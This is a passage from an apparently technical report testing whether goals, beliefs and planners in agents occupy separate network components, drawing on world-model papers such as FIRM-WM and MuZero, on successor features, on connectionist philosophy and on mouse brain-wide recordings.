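Replacing the goal image does not change the predictions, so the goal is causally isolated from the world model by construction. However, goals and beliefs share units, because the same encoder processes the current image and the goal image. Its units hold a belief in one pass and a goal in the next, so the two are separated partly by time, as in an unrolled recurrent network.

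Wu and colleagues compared FIRM-WM with LeWM, an earlier world model that uses one learned code both for prediction and for measuring distance to the goal. FIRM-WM succeeded more often at moving between two rooms (99.0% against 89%), controlling a jointed arm (92.7% against 88%) and handling a cube (88.0% against 70%). It did worse at pushing a T-shaped block (75.7% against 90.0%). The researchers suggest this is because its compact model cannot follow sustained contact between objects.

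The three gains cannot be credited to separation alone, because FIRM-WM also trained on the true positions of objects and on recordings of what different actions do from the same starting point. Without those recordings, its success rate fell to 89.3% on the arm, barely above LeWM, and to 79.7% on the cube.

### Separate factors and the planner that uses them

Dividing the world model does not always help the agent. In *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to represent the scene, the agent and other moving objects with three separate factors. In this report's terms, all three are beliefs. To train and test the separation, they chose several paths for the agent and several for the other objects and recorded every combination, so that they could change either the agent's path or the objects' paths while holding the other fixed.

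In a gridworld, the code for the agent initially changed 0.51 times as much when only the other objects moved as when the agent did. Training reduced this ratio to 0.13, and the corresponding ratio for the other objects from 1.21 to 0.15. The training worked much less well in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the code for other vehicles still responded more than ten times as strongly to the agent's movements as to the vehicles' own.

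They then gave the factors to three planners. Two search for actions that bring the predicted code close to the goal's code. The third, Shi and colleagues' own, uses the factors to improve its estimates of where the agent, the goal and the obstacles are, then looks for a route. The table shows the percentage of successful runs with the original code and with the factors added. The planners differ in training and computing used, so the fair comparison is within each row.

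| Environment | Planner | Original code | Factors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Cross-entropy search | 13.6 | 19.2 |
| Gridworld | Beam search | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| Gridworld | Their own | 78.8 | 82.4 |
| MetaDrive | Cross-entropy search | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| MetaDrive | Beam search | 78.7 | 47.1 |
| MetaDrive | Their own | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| CARLA (driving) | Cross-entropy search | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| CARLA (driving) | Beam search | 92.2 | 89.8 |
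| CARLA (driving) | Their own | 97.6 | 98.0 |

The same factors slightly help one planner and severely impair another. Shi and colleagues conclude that the factors' usefulness depends on the task and on the interface through which the planner receives them. A code can represent the agent and the traffic separately even when distances in that code are a poor measure of how far the agent is from its goal.

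Good planning does not require separation either. In *Representation World Model*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put states, transitions and plans into one space. They train an encoder so that points along a straight line from the current state's code to the goal's code can be turned into the actions that reach the goal. The agent does not need to search or separately predict what its actions will do. On versions of the four tasks that Wu and colleagues used, it succeeded 98.25% of the time on average, including 95.4% on pushing the block. The test procedures differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result makes it hard to argue that performance alone will lead designers to separate the components.

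### Goals that leak into the planner

An agent's goals, beliefs and planning can still mix when each has its own module. If the modules train together, the signal that rewards reaching the goal also passes through the planner, which can then learn tendencies that suit the goals used in training. Yuan and colleagues describe a related problem in which an encoder and a planner learn together from actions, and the training constrains their joint output but not what each one computes.

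A fruit-seeking agent might have separate modules for its goal, belief and planner. If its goal in training was always apples, the planner can learn p = w and ignore the goal module, which still outputs "apple". The modules share no units, yet the preference for apples is in the planner. Swaps would reveal this, because replacing "apple" with "pear" would not change the move.

Training on both fruits removes that shortcut but permits a subtler one. The planner could learn one routine for fetching apples and another for fetching pears, and use the goal module only to choose between them. Every swap of goal or belief then gives the predicted move, and the components are disjoint and causally isolated. But the agent can't fetch a plum, even if its goal module can represent plums and its belief module can detect one, because the knowledge of how to pursue each goal is in the planner. This is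 much as Rohin Shah expected when he doubted that anyone could simply retarget a trained system's search.

Designers can block this route by not training the modules together. FIRM-WM's search procedure doesn't learn, and its world model learns without rewards, so neither can acquire routines for rewarded goals. Shi and colleagues freeze their encoder and factors before they train the parts that feed the planner. Goals can still influence a world model through the designer. FIRM-WM's configuration consists of positions and angles because its tasks require them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know the relevant variables in advance. If someone asked the system to find a red object, its configuration couldn't represent the colour.

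Testing with new goals would reveal a planner that has one routine for apples and another for pears. Another test would connect one agent's planner to the goal module of an agent trained on different fruits. If the combination works, the planner doesn't depend on the particular goals it trained with. Failure would be harder to interpret, because modules trained together can develop an encoding that other modules don't share. If one agent's goal module represents "apple" as +1 and another's as −1, their planners would fail when exchanged, even if both were general. Fixing the meaning of the connection beforehand, as FIRM-WM does with its labelled positions and angles, removes that ambiguity.

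## When beliefs and plans depend on the goal

Two components can occupy separate parts of a network even when one has shaped the other. For example, FIRM-WM's goal is separate from its world model, but its designers chose what the world model covers based on the tasks they had in mind. Two components have overlapping storage when the same units or directions hold both, and dependent content when what one represents depends on the other, wherever the network stores them.

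Beliefs and plans can come to depend on the goal during a run, as when a new goal makes an agent attend to different things, or during training, when the goal determines which facts the network learns. Interchange interventions can detect dependence that arises during a run, but they can miss dependence that arises during training, because a swap doesn't add facts the network never learned.

A network can therefore meet the disjointness requirement *emptily*, meaning its components don't overlap but separating them brings none of the expected benefits. None of the researchers below set out to test the requirement, so the conclusions about it are inferences.

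### World models that are right only about value

Designers usually train an agent's world model to predict the next state accurately. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a model of limited size should mainly capture what planning will use.

Planning relies on estimates of value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a state. If v gives the value of each state, a planner improves its estimate for state s by computing

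expected value of (r + γ × v(s′)),

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and a set of functions v if they always give the same result here. They may disagree about everything else.

For example, suppose an agent values an apple at 10, a plum at 5 and a pear at 0, and a closed box is equally likely to hold an apple or a pear. Opening the box is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A model in which the box always holds a plum also gives 5, so it is value equivalent for this goal, although it is wrong about the box. If the agent later values only pears, at 10 each, opening the box is still worth 5, but the model gives 0.

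A designer could store this model in one module and the values of the fruits in another. After a goal swap, the agent would act as a pear-lover who expected a plum should, so the swap would succeed. But the requirement would be met only trivially, because pursuing the new goal well depends on knowing that the box may hold a pear, and the old goal gave the network no reason to learn this.

More varied goals reduce the problem. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains. In a world with 10 states, 4 actions and known rewards, the transition probabilities have 360 free dimensions. If a model must be right for 4 independent policies and 5 independent functions, at most 10 × (40 − 4 × 5) = 200 dimensions remain free. With 10 independent functions, none remain. A function that is a weighted sum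 of the others adds no constraint, so many similar goals may teach the network little more than a few would.

Efficiency is a reason to let beliefs depend on the goal. In a four-room maze and a catching game, Grimm and colleagues found that agents planned better with value-equivalent models than with models trained to predict states, especially when the models had little capacity. An agent with a narrow goal and a small network may therefore do better if its beliefs depend on its goal.

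### MuZero

The best-known example is MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes three learned functions. The first converts observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third computes a value and a policy from the hidden state. A hand-written tree search uses all three to choose a move.

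The network is trained to predict the reward, the value and the policy. Nothing requires its hidden state to match the real state of the game or to retain enough information to reconstruct the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that an agent that learns its representation, model and planning separately can't adapt the representation and model to suit the planning.

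The search procedure is separate from the rest, but the goal is not clearly separate from the world model. The same hidden state is used to predict both what will happen and who will win, and no input specifies what counts as winning. The goal and the world model therefore probably share units. A suitable rotation of the hidden state might still separate them, but the experiments did not test this.

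Later work shows how much MuZero's model depends on what it was trained for. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) shows that the model generalises poorly to policies it has not seen, which limits how much further planning can improve MuZero's play. The search partly compensates by favouring actions that the learned policy already recommends, where the model is more accurate. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which MuZero was also trained to reconstruct its observations. This made the model more faithful to the environment without fundamentally changing the role of planning, so designers can reduce the model's dependence on the goal by training it to predict something besides value.

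### Successor features

Another approach represents the goal separately but merges the belief with the plan. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features φ, such as the numbers of apples and pears the agent picks up. The reward is the weighted sum φ · w, where w holds the value of each feature. When an animal goes from hungry to thirsty, w changes but φ stays the same.

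The value Q of an action is the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Since w is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum:

Q = E[φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ · w

Here E is the expected value. The vector ψ, called the successor features, predicts how much of each feature the agent will collect if it takes the action and then follows its usual policy, with later amounts counting for less.

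Suppose γ is 0.9. If the agent goes left, it reaches an apple at the first step and a pear at the third. If it goes right, it reaches a pear at the second step and nothing afterwards.

| Action | ψ (apples, pears) | Q for w = (1, 0), wants apples | Q for w = (0, 1), wants pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0.81) | 1 | 0.81 |
| Right | (0, 0.9) | 0 | 0.9 |

The agent goes left for apples and right for pears. A network could keep the goal w in separate units. The goal would then pass the test, because replacing w would change the agent's choice as predicted without altering ψ.

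Suppose the agent's usual policy is to stop once it has an apple, and three pears lie just beyond the apple on the left. Then ψ for going left is (1, 0), exactly as it would be if there were no pears. Because ψ is the same in both cases, no re-coding of it can separate the belief "there are no pears" from the plan "I will stop before I reach them". If the agent keeps no other record of the pears, disjointness fails for the belief and the plan.

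An old goal can also persist in ψ. If the agent learned to stop at the apple because it wanted apples, changing w to (0, 1) makes it rate the left path at 0, and it misses three pears. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and rating each action by the best of them. If the value estimates are wrong by at most ε, the resulting policy is worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. But this doesn't guarantee that the agent will collect the three pears if none of the stored policies does.

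The choice of features also matters. Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula fits any reward exactly if one of the features is the reward itself. Then w only has to pick out that feature, and φ contains everything specific to the goal. The weights still have their own units, so the network meets the requirement without separating the goal-specific information from φ.

### States that depend on the goal

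In both of these approaches, the agent still has states that don't depend on its goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that goals determine which states an agent distinguishes. It draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects under one concept, such as "cup", because the objects serve the same purpose.

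In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences. Distributions that the goal ranks as equal form a single *telic state*. Suppose six routes lead from your home to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your favourite café form one state and the rest form another.

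Suppose an interchange intervention takes a base agent that wants only to reach the park and gives it the goal of a source agent that also wants coffee. The causal model now needs the base agent's belief about whether its route passes the café, but the base agent never drew that distinction. A causal model with a fixed belief variable doesn't describe this agent, so asking whether the belief is disjoint from the goal is the wrong question. A better causal model would include an arrow from the goal to the states. Researchers could then test whether a new goal changes the states as predicted.

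The theory allows beliefs that are independent of the goal. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what experiences each policy would bring. That model could have its own subspace even if the telic states did not. The evidence about brains is also tentative. Amir and colleagues predict that regions researchers associate with either states or values will encode the two jointly. They cite findings of such a mixture in prefrontal areas but call their predictions speculative.

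### Goals that contain beliefs

The goal's representation can also depend on beliefs. Some agents receive their goal as a list of travel times to it from fixed landmarks. If the goal is 4, 7 and 2 steps from the landmarks, the code is (4, 7, 2). A new wall that lengthens the first route by five steps changes the code to (9, 7, 2), although the destination is the same. The goal code can have its own units and still contain much of the world model, so the subspaces would be disjoint without separating goals from beliefs.

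Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated exact codes of this kind for simulated robots in mazes, using up to 256 landmarks, and then corrupted them. In one large maze, they corrupted the code until it tended to rank distant goals in reverse order. Success fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points under two learning methods, too little to distinguish from chance. Adding features that described the robot's own position raised success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one of the methods. A probe could therefore find detailed information about the maze in the goal code even though the robot hardly used it.

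### Planning without a stored world model

An agent may also have no stored belief to overlap with its goal or planner. Suppose the fruit-seeking agent wants the apple, and its evidence favours the apple being on the left by 4 to 1. An agent with a separate world model would compute an 80% chance that it is there, store that figure and then plan.

Another agent starts with an undecided plan and repeats three steps:

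1. Guess where the apple is.
2. Score the guess against the evidence, which gives 4 for left and 1 for right.
3. Shift the plan towards the guess in proportion to the score.

If it guesses each side equally often, its plan moves four times as far to the left as to the right, so it ends up going left, just as the agent with the stored belief does. But at any moment it holds only one guess and its score, never the 80% figure. This method generally takes more computation, though it can save memory when there are many possible worlds.

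This agent meets the requirement trivially, because it has no overall belief that could overlap with its plan. An editor could change what the agent believes only by altering the evidence or the rule that scores its guesses.

MuZero's search does something similar on a larger scale. It runs only 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, so it never covers every possible future. In Atari, MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move to its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy network had already learned much of what searching provides. If so, part of the planning was built into weights trained for one particular objective.

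### What an agent's choices reveal about its world model

An observer may be able to work out a world model from an agent's choices even if the agent stores no explicit one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible for any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

The method offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability P. An experimenter asks the agent to press it 100 times and get either at most k openings or more than k. The agent's first action shows which result it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely result, so if it chooses "more than k" when k is 69 but "at most k" when k is 70, P must be about 0.7.

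The theorem bounds the error of the recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and the agent matches the best possible one (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. With δ = 0.5 and n = 51, the bound rises only to about 0.14. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with low average error even from agents that completely failed at some goals.

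The original proof assumes a finite world with stable rules, in which the agent sees the full state and chooses without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that choose randomly or see only part of the state. If every state looks the same to the agent, however, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have learned any transition probabilities.

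The theorem doesn't show where a network stores its world model or whether that model is separate from the network's goals, because the recovery method uses only the agent's choices. If two general agents always make the same choices, the method recovers the same model from both, even if one keeps its beliefs in separate units and the other mixes them with its goals. The method would also work on an enormous table that listed an action for every history and goal but contained no probabilities. Richens and colleagues caution that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

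The theorem does constrain the model's content, because an agent that can pursue many goals can't rely on a model that is right for only one of them, such as the model with a plum in the box. This fits Grimm and colleagues' finding that more policies and value functions bring a model closer to the truth, although the two results make different assumptions. Training on varied goals should therefore make it less likely that disjointness holds only in an empty sense, whether or not the training makes the components disjoint.

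Some tests intervene on an agent's supposed world model and check that its behaviour changes consistently. Richens and colleagues object that assuming the agent responds consistently is close to assuming it has a causal world model, so the argument risks being circular. The objection seems weaker when researchers measure the responses, because an intervention can fail to produce a consistent change.

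### Preferences that fit several beliefs and goals

Decision theorists have long tried to recover both beliefs and goals from an agent's preferences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a theory, with axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which every proposition has a probability and a desirability. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends".

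A swim might cause cramp, so its desirability is the average of its desirability with and without cramp, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it. If the chance of cramp is 10%, swimming is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the chance rises to 40%, it is worth −2. Swimming with cramp can itself be split into cases where the swimmer drowns and cases where they don't, and each of these can be split again, without end. Every proposition's desirability therefore depends on beliefs, so a causal model of such an agent needs an arrow from its beliefs to its desirabilities.

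The theory also allows the same preferences to fit different beliefs. Let P be a proposition's probability and D its desirability, on a scale where a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0. One can replace them with

P′ = P + cPD and D′ = aD/(1 + cD),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cD above 0 for every proposition. For a box that must hold either an apple or a pear, a = 1 and c = ½ give the following:

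| Proposition | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box holds an apple | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| The box holds a pear | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the original version, the agent considers the two fruits equally likely and dislikes the pear as much as it likes the apple. In the other, it considers the apple three times as likely as the pear, but dislikes the pear three times as much as it likes the apple. The average desirability is 0 in both versions. In the second, the calculation is 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.

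The ranking stays the same because D′ rises whenever D does. The new desirabilities also average correctly, because both P′ and P′ × D′ add up over propositions that exclude each other. The example with two propositions only illustrates the arithmetic, since many other numbers would also fit a ranking of so few items. The full theory requires a set in which every proposition divides into further ones. Bolker proved that, given such a set and preferences that satisfy the axioms, all pairs of probabilities and desirabilities that fit those preferences are related by transformations of this kind.

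The preferences do fix the probabilities if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because c must then be 0, as Broome explains. The forum post *subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another remedy, which is to use the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable as additional evidence. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory also fixes the probabilities, but it requires preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather.

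A network's internals can provide evidence that the agent's preferences don't, but how much depends on the version of the requirement. If one unit holds P and another holds D, reading the network as holding P′ requires multiplying the two units, so allowing only linear re-codings favours reading it as holding P. If the second unit holds P × D instead, P′ is the first unit plus half the second. A rule that lets subspaces meet only at zero then permits both readings, and both fit all the agent's preferences.

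We can't use disjointness to choose between these readings, because the requirement tests whether two quantities are separate, and here we are unsure which quantities are the belief and the goal. The agent's experience may help. If half of the boxes it has opened held apples, the number at 0.5 is a better candidate for its belief than the one at 0.75.

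## Real agents that the requirement would reject, and weaker conditions that keep them

A network can meet the disjointness requirement and gain nothing from it. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent that plainly has goals and beliefs could fail because it stores them in overlapping places. The charge rests on three claims that can't all be true:

1. A system has a goal, a belief and a planner only if the three occupy separate parts of it.
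2. People and mice have goals, beliefs and planners.
3. In people and mice, the three do not occupy separate parts.

Anyone who is confident that the people and the mice are agents has to give up the requirement. Around 1990, some philosophers instead kept a similar requirement and asked whether people have beliefs at all. Their argument is about separating one belief from another, and the brain studies below are about variables in laboratory tasks, so applying either to the separation of goals, beliefs and planners is an inference.

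### An argument that there may be no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the assumption in everyday psychology that beliefs and desires are states that have a meaning, cause other thoughts and actions, and are "functionally discrete", so that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

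Discreteness also means that one belief can affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect. Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, Clouseau concludes that he is lying. In everyday psychology, we assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

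Ramsey and colleagues describe a class of networks in which they can find no such facts. These networks spread each piece of information over many weights, have hidden units with no obvious individual meanings, and are intended as theories of thought itself, not only of the hardware beneath it. If the best theory of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, they argue, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't. They don't argue that human memory works like this, and they expect some readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the networks.

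Their example, Network A, judges whether simple sentences are true. It has 16 input units, eight for an animal and eight for a property, along with four hidden units and one output unit. "Dogs have fur", for example, is encoded as 11000011 00001111. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. Nearly every weight helps with many sentences, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one sentence contributed to its answer about another. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not identify any of the differences as the added belief.

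The input codes weaken this example in two ways that Ramsey and colleagues don't discuss. Network A may not need to store sixteen separate facts, because one rule covers them all. A sentence about dogs or cats is true if the property's code switches on at least four of its eight units, and a sentence about fish is true if the code switches on fewer than four. The rule also gives the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which Network A judged correctly without having seen them in training. If the network learned something like this rule, a search for sixteen separate beliefs would fail because the network doesn't have them.

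An editor can also add the seventeenth belief on its own. The code for "eggs" switches on two input units that stay at 0 in all sixteen original sentences, so the eight weights leading from those units have no effect on the original answers. The editor can set these weights so that "eggs" affects every hidden unit exactly as "fins" does. Network A would then classify "fish have eggs" as true, and its original sixteen answers would be exactly the same. The widespread differences between the two trained networks therefore don't show that adding one belief requires widespread changes.

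This edit is easy only because the two input units were unused, and one could object that the part it changes isn't distributed. Removing "dogs have fur" without disturbing the other sentences would be a harder test. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden but discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to critics to show that such a code is likely.

The argument also concerns whether beliefs are stored separately from one another, which is a finer division than the disjointness requirement calls for. A network could mix all its beliefs together in one subspace and still meet the requirement, as long as its goals were stored in another. Ramsey and colleagues say that their argument extends to desires, but their network has none.

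### Where else discreteness might be found

One reply is that each sentence produces its own pattern of activity in the hidden units, and that this pattern is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. People believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while hardly ever thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. A test that divides up activations can therefore examine only the goals and beliefs a network is using at that moment. Goals and beliefs can also produce distinct patterns without occupying separate parts of the network. For example, a single unit with the value k = 2g + w stores both the goal g and the belief w, and its value is different for each combination of the two.

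Patterns can also vary with context. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) describes a network of Paul Smolensky's that represents scenes involving coffee. The network has no single pattern for coffee, because the pattern in each scene carries traces of that scene. If an agent encoded its goal like this, a subspace fitted in one setting could miss the goal in another, even though the agent pursued it reliably in both.

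Lasting beliefs might instead be dispositions to produce certain patterns. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but deny that they are discrete, since the same weights underlie all of them. Smolensky's reply defends the idea that networks with the same belief share a property that can figure in scientific laws. To see how this could work, consider a network without hidden units that answers "true" whenever the weights from its active inputs add up to more than 0. In every such network that accepts "dogs have fur", the same eight weights add up to more than 0. "Dogs have paws" also involves eight weights, six of them the same, but an editor can still reverse one belief without the other by changing a weight that they don't share. (This simple network could not learn all sixteen sentences.) On this view, a disjointness test should examine weights and measure what an editor can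 change independently, since the stored beliefs may share most of their weights.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed testing whether a belief is active by asking what would have happened without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and dials 999. They would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialled even without the belief that cats have fur. Clark's test doesn't require the two beliefs to occupy separate places.

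Stich objects that the test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train but would otherwise have remembered the hotel, removing the train belief doesn't change his conclusion, so the test wrongly counts that belief as idle. An experimenter with access to the network can remove the hotel belief first and then test the train belief, which shows that the train belief *can* produce the conclusion. To learn whether it did so this time, the experimenter would also have to find a record of which belief the network retrieved. Interchange interventions have the same limit, because they show what a component can do more directly than what it did on a particular run.

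### Whether shared storage makes a belief idle

In their original argument, Ramsey and colleagues conclude that a belief causes nothing because the network has no separate part for it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that this follows only if a state must have its own part to be a cause, which they don't argue for. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell disease, which has a definite effect in genetics even if the chemical structures that make it up have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry.

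Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offer a counterexample to the claim that whenever a set of units and connections is active, every representation stored in it is active too. According to Egan, one can add a single distributed representation to their network, or delete one, without losing the rest. If Forster and Saidel are right, a test that requires beliefs to occupy disjoint sets of units can reject a system whose beliefs are discrete in every sense that matters to everyday psychology, which requires only that beliefs play separate roles in the agent's thinking.

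Another objection is that Network A is too simple to stand for a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that networks of its type, which pass information only forwards, can't explain even short-term memory. Whether more capable networks also lack discrete beliefs therefore remains open, and a small network's failure on the disjointness test is weak evidence that larger ones would fail it.

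Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the argument. If everyday psychology is wrong that beliefs are discrete, there may be no beliefs, or people may only have been mistaken about what beliefs are like. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that their planets didn't exist. Stich now thinks it likely that no fact settles which description is right for beliefs. A proponent of the disjointness requirement faces the same choice when a network fails to meet it. The network may have no goal, or the requirement may be a mistaken theory of goals.

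### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, an agent can have beliefs and desires no matter how it stores them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them one by one. Suppose a picture of black and white stripes has 900 dots, and someone flips nine of them at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while describing the stripes and the positions of the nine exceptions takes little more than 90. If someone instead flips each dot with a probability of one half, describing the stripes no longer shortens the description, so that pattern no longer exists. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. They are real because describing a person in those terms lets us predict a great deal with little effort, and they can hold despite some exceptions.

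On this view, a mouse has goals if its behaviour has the right pattern, even if its brain stores them in a way that overlaps with its beliefs and planning. The disjointness test would still help an engineer who wants to edit a goal, but it couldn't show whether the goal exists.

Dennett's standard can rule out some false goals without requiring separate subspaces. For the device that always moves left, "it always moves left" is shorter than any account of its goals and beliefs and predicts its behaviour just as well, so that account adds nothing. But the standard can't distinguish the fruit-seeking agent from the lookup table that behaves exactly like it, because the same description compresses the behaviour of both equally well. Evidence that the table has no goal would have to come from inside it or from its behaviour in situations outside its list.

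Dennett also allows that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct. This view suits prediction better than editing, because an engineer who wants to replace "the" goal needs a place to intervene, and two equally good descriptions may lead to different edits.

### Expectations and choices across the mouse brain

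Animals are a harder case for the requirement than Network A, because few people would deny that a mouse has goals and expectations. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) is the largest study of the question so far. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a reward by turning a small wheel to bring the patch to the centre. The researchers inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 neurons, of which they counted 75,708 as well isolated from their neighbours.

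Signals about the patch appeared first in the classical visual areas and later in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also encoded the choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread.

A companion study, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), examined what the mice expected. The patch appeared on one side with 80% probability, and the favoured side switched occasionally without warning. On some trials the patch was invisible, and the mice, relying only on experience, still chose correctly about 59% of the time. The researchers could decode this expectation from at least 20% to 30% of brain regions, including both an early visual relay and the primary visual cortex, as well as motor and high-level frontal areas. They think this spread fits a model in which regions pass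 estimates back and forth in loops better than one in which only decision areas use the expectation.

An expectation about where the patch will appear is a belief, and the coming movement is close to a plan. If "separate" means separate brain regions, the mouse fails the requirement. The Sokoban network similarly fails the layer version, because its plan is in all three layers. But a region holds many neurons, so two variables can share a region and still use different neurons, or different directions in the activity of the same neurons. The region-level results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

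They also provide little evidence about goals, because every mouse worked for the same reward throughout, so its goal never varied, as in Sokoban. A better test would train mice to work sometimes for water and sometimes for food, and compare where the brain encodes the current goal with where it encodes the expectation. It would also need some agreement on what counts as a place. As Mace notes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, researchers often don't define this precisely, and treat neurons, spikes, chemical processes or other patterns as the carriers of a representation.

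### Neurons that respond to combinations

Recordings from single neurons are more direct evidence against the unit version. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen, and in what order. Two kinds of memory test and twelve possible sequences gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations, such as a certain object in a certain type of test. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the whole population even after removing each neuron's own preference for that aspect. The activity had fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing helps them perform the task.

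The fruit-seeking agent shows why mixing can help. With the goal and the belief in separate units, no weighted sum of the two gives the plan g × w, so the next layer has to take an absolute value. Suppose instead that the layer has four neurons, each of which is active for one combination: apple-left, apple-right, pear-left and pear-right. Then weighted sums give all three components:

| Component | Apple-left | Apple-right | Pear-left | Pear-right |
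|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Belief | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Plan | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

No neuron belongs to a single component, so the agent fails the unit version of the requirement. It still passes the geometric test for orthogonal subspaces, because the three rows are perpendicular and the goal, the belief and the plan each have their own line.

Goal swaps at this layer still succeed in only 8 of 16 cases. If an agent wants the apple and believes it is on the left, its activity is (1, 0, 0, 0). Changing the activity only along the goal's line, from "apple" to "pear", gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The belief still reads "left", but so does the plan, because this layer had already computed the plan from the old goal. The next layer uses that plan, so the agent goes left when it should go right for the pear.

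The swap comes too late in the computation. If an earlier layer holds g and w before they combine, a swap there lets the four neurons respond to the new goal, and the agent moves as predicted. A poor score in one layer or brain area can therefore result from testing a place where the components have already combined. A brain with many loops between its areas may have few places where the components are still separate.

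### Decodable in many places, used in few

The mouse studies recorded activity without switching any of it off, so they show where information is available but not where the mouse uses it. An area could carry a copy of the choice that nothing else uses, like the note unit in the device with the false goal.

Steinmetz and colleagues had already found in 2019 that some signals are more localized than others in the mouse brain. They recorded about 30,000 neurons in 42 regions during a similar task. Neurons in nearly every region responded when the mouse began to move, whichever way it turned, but only neurons in parts of the cortex, basal ganglia and midbrain encoded which way it was about to turn.

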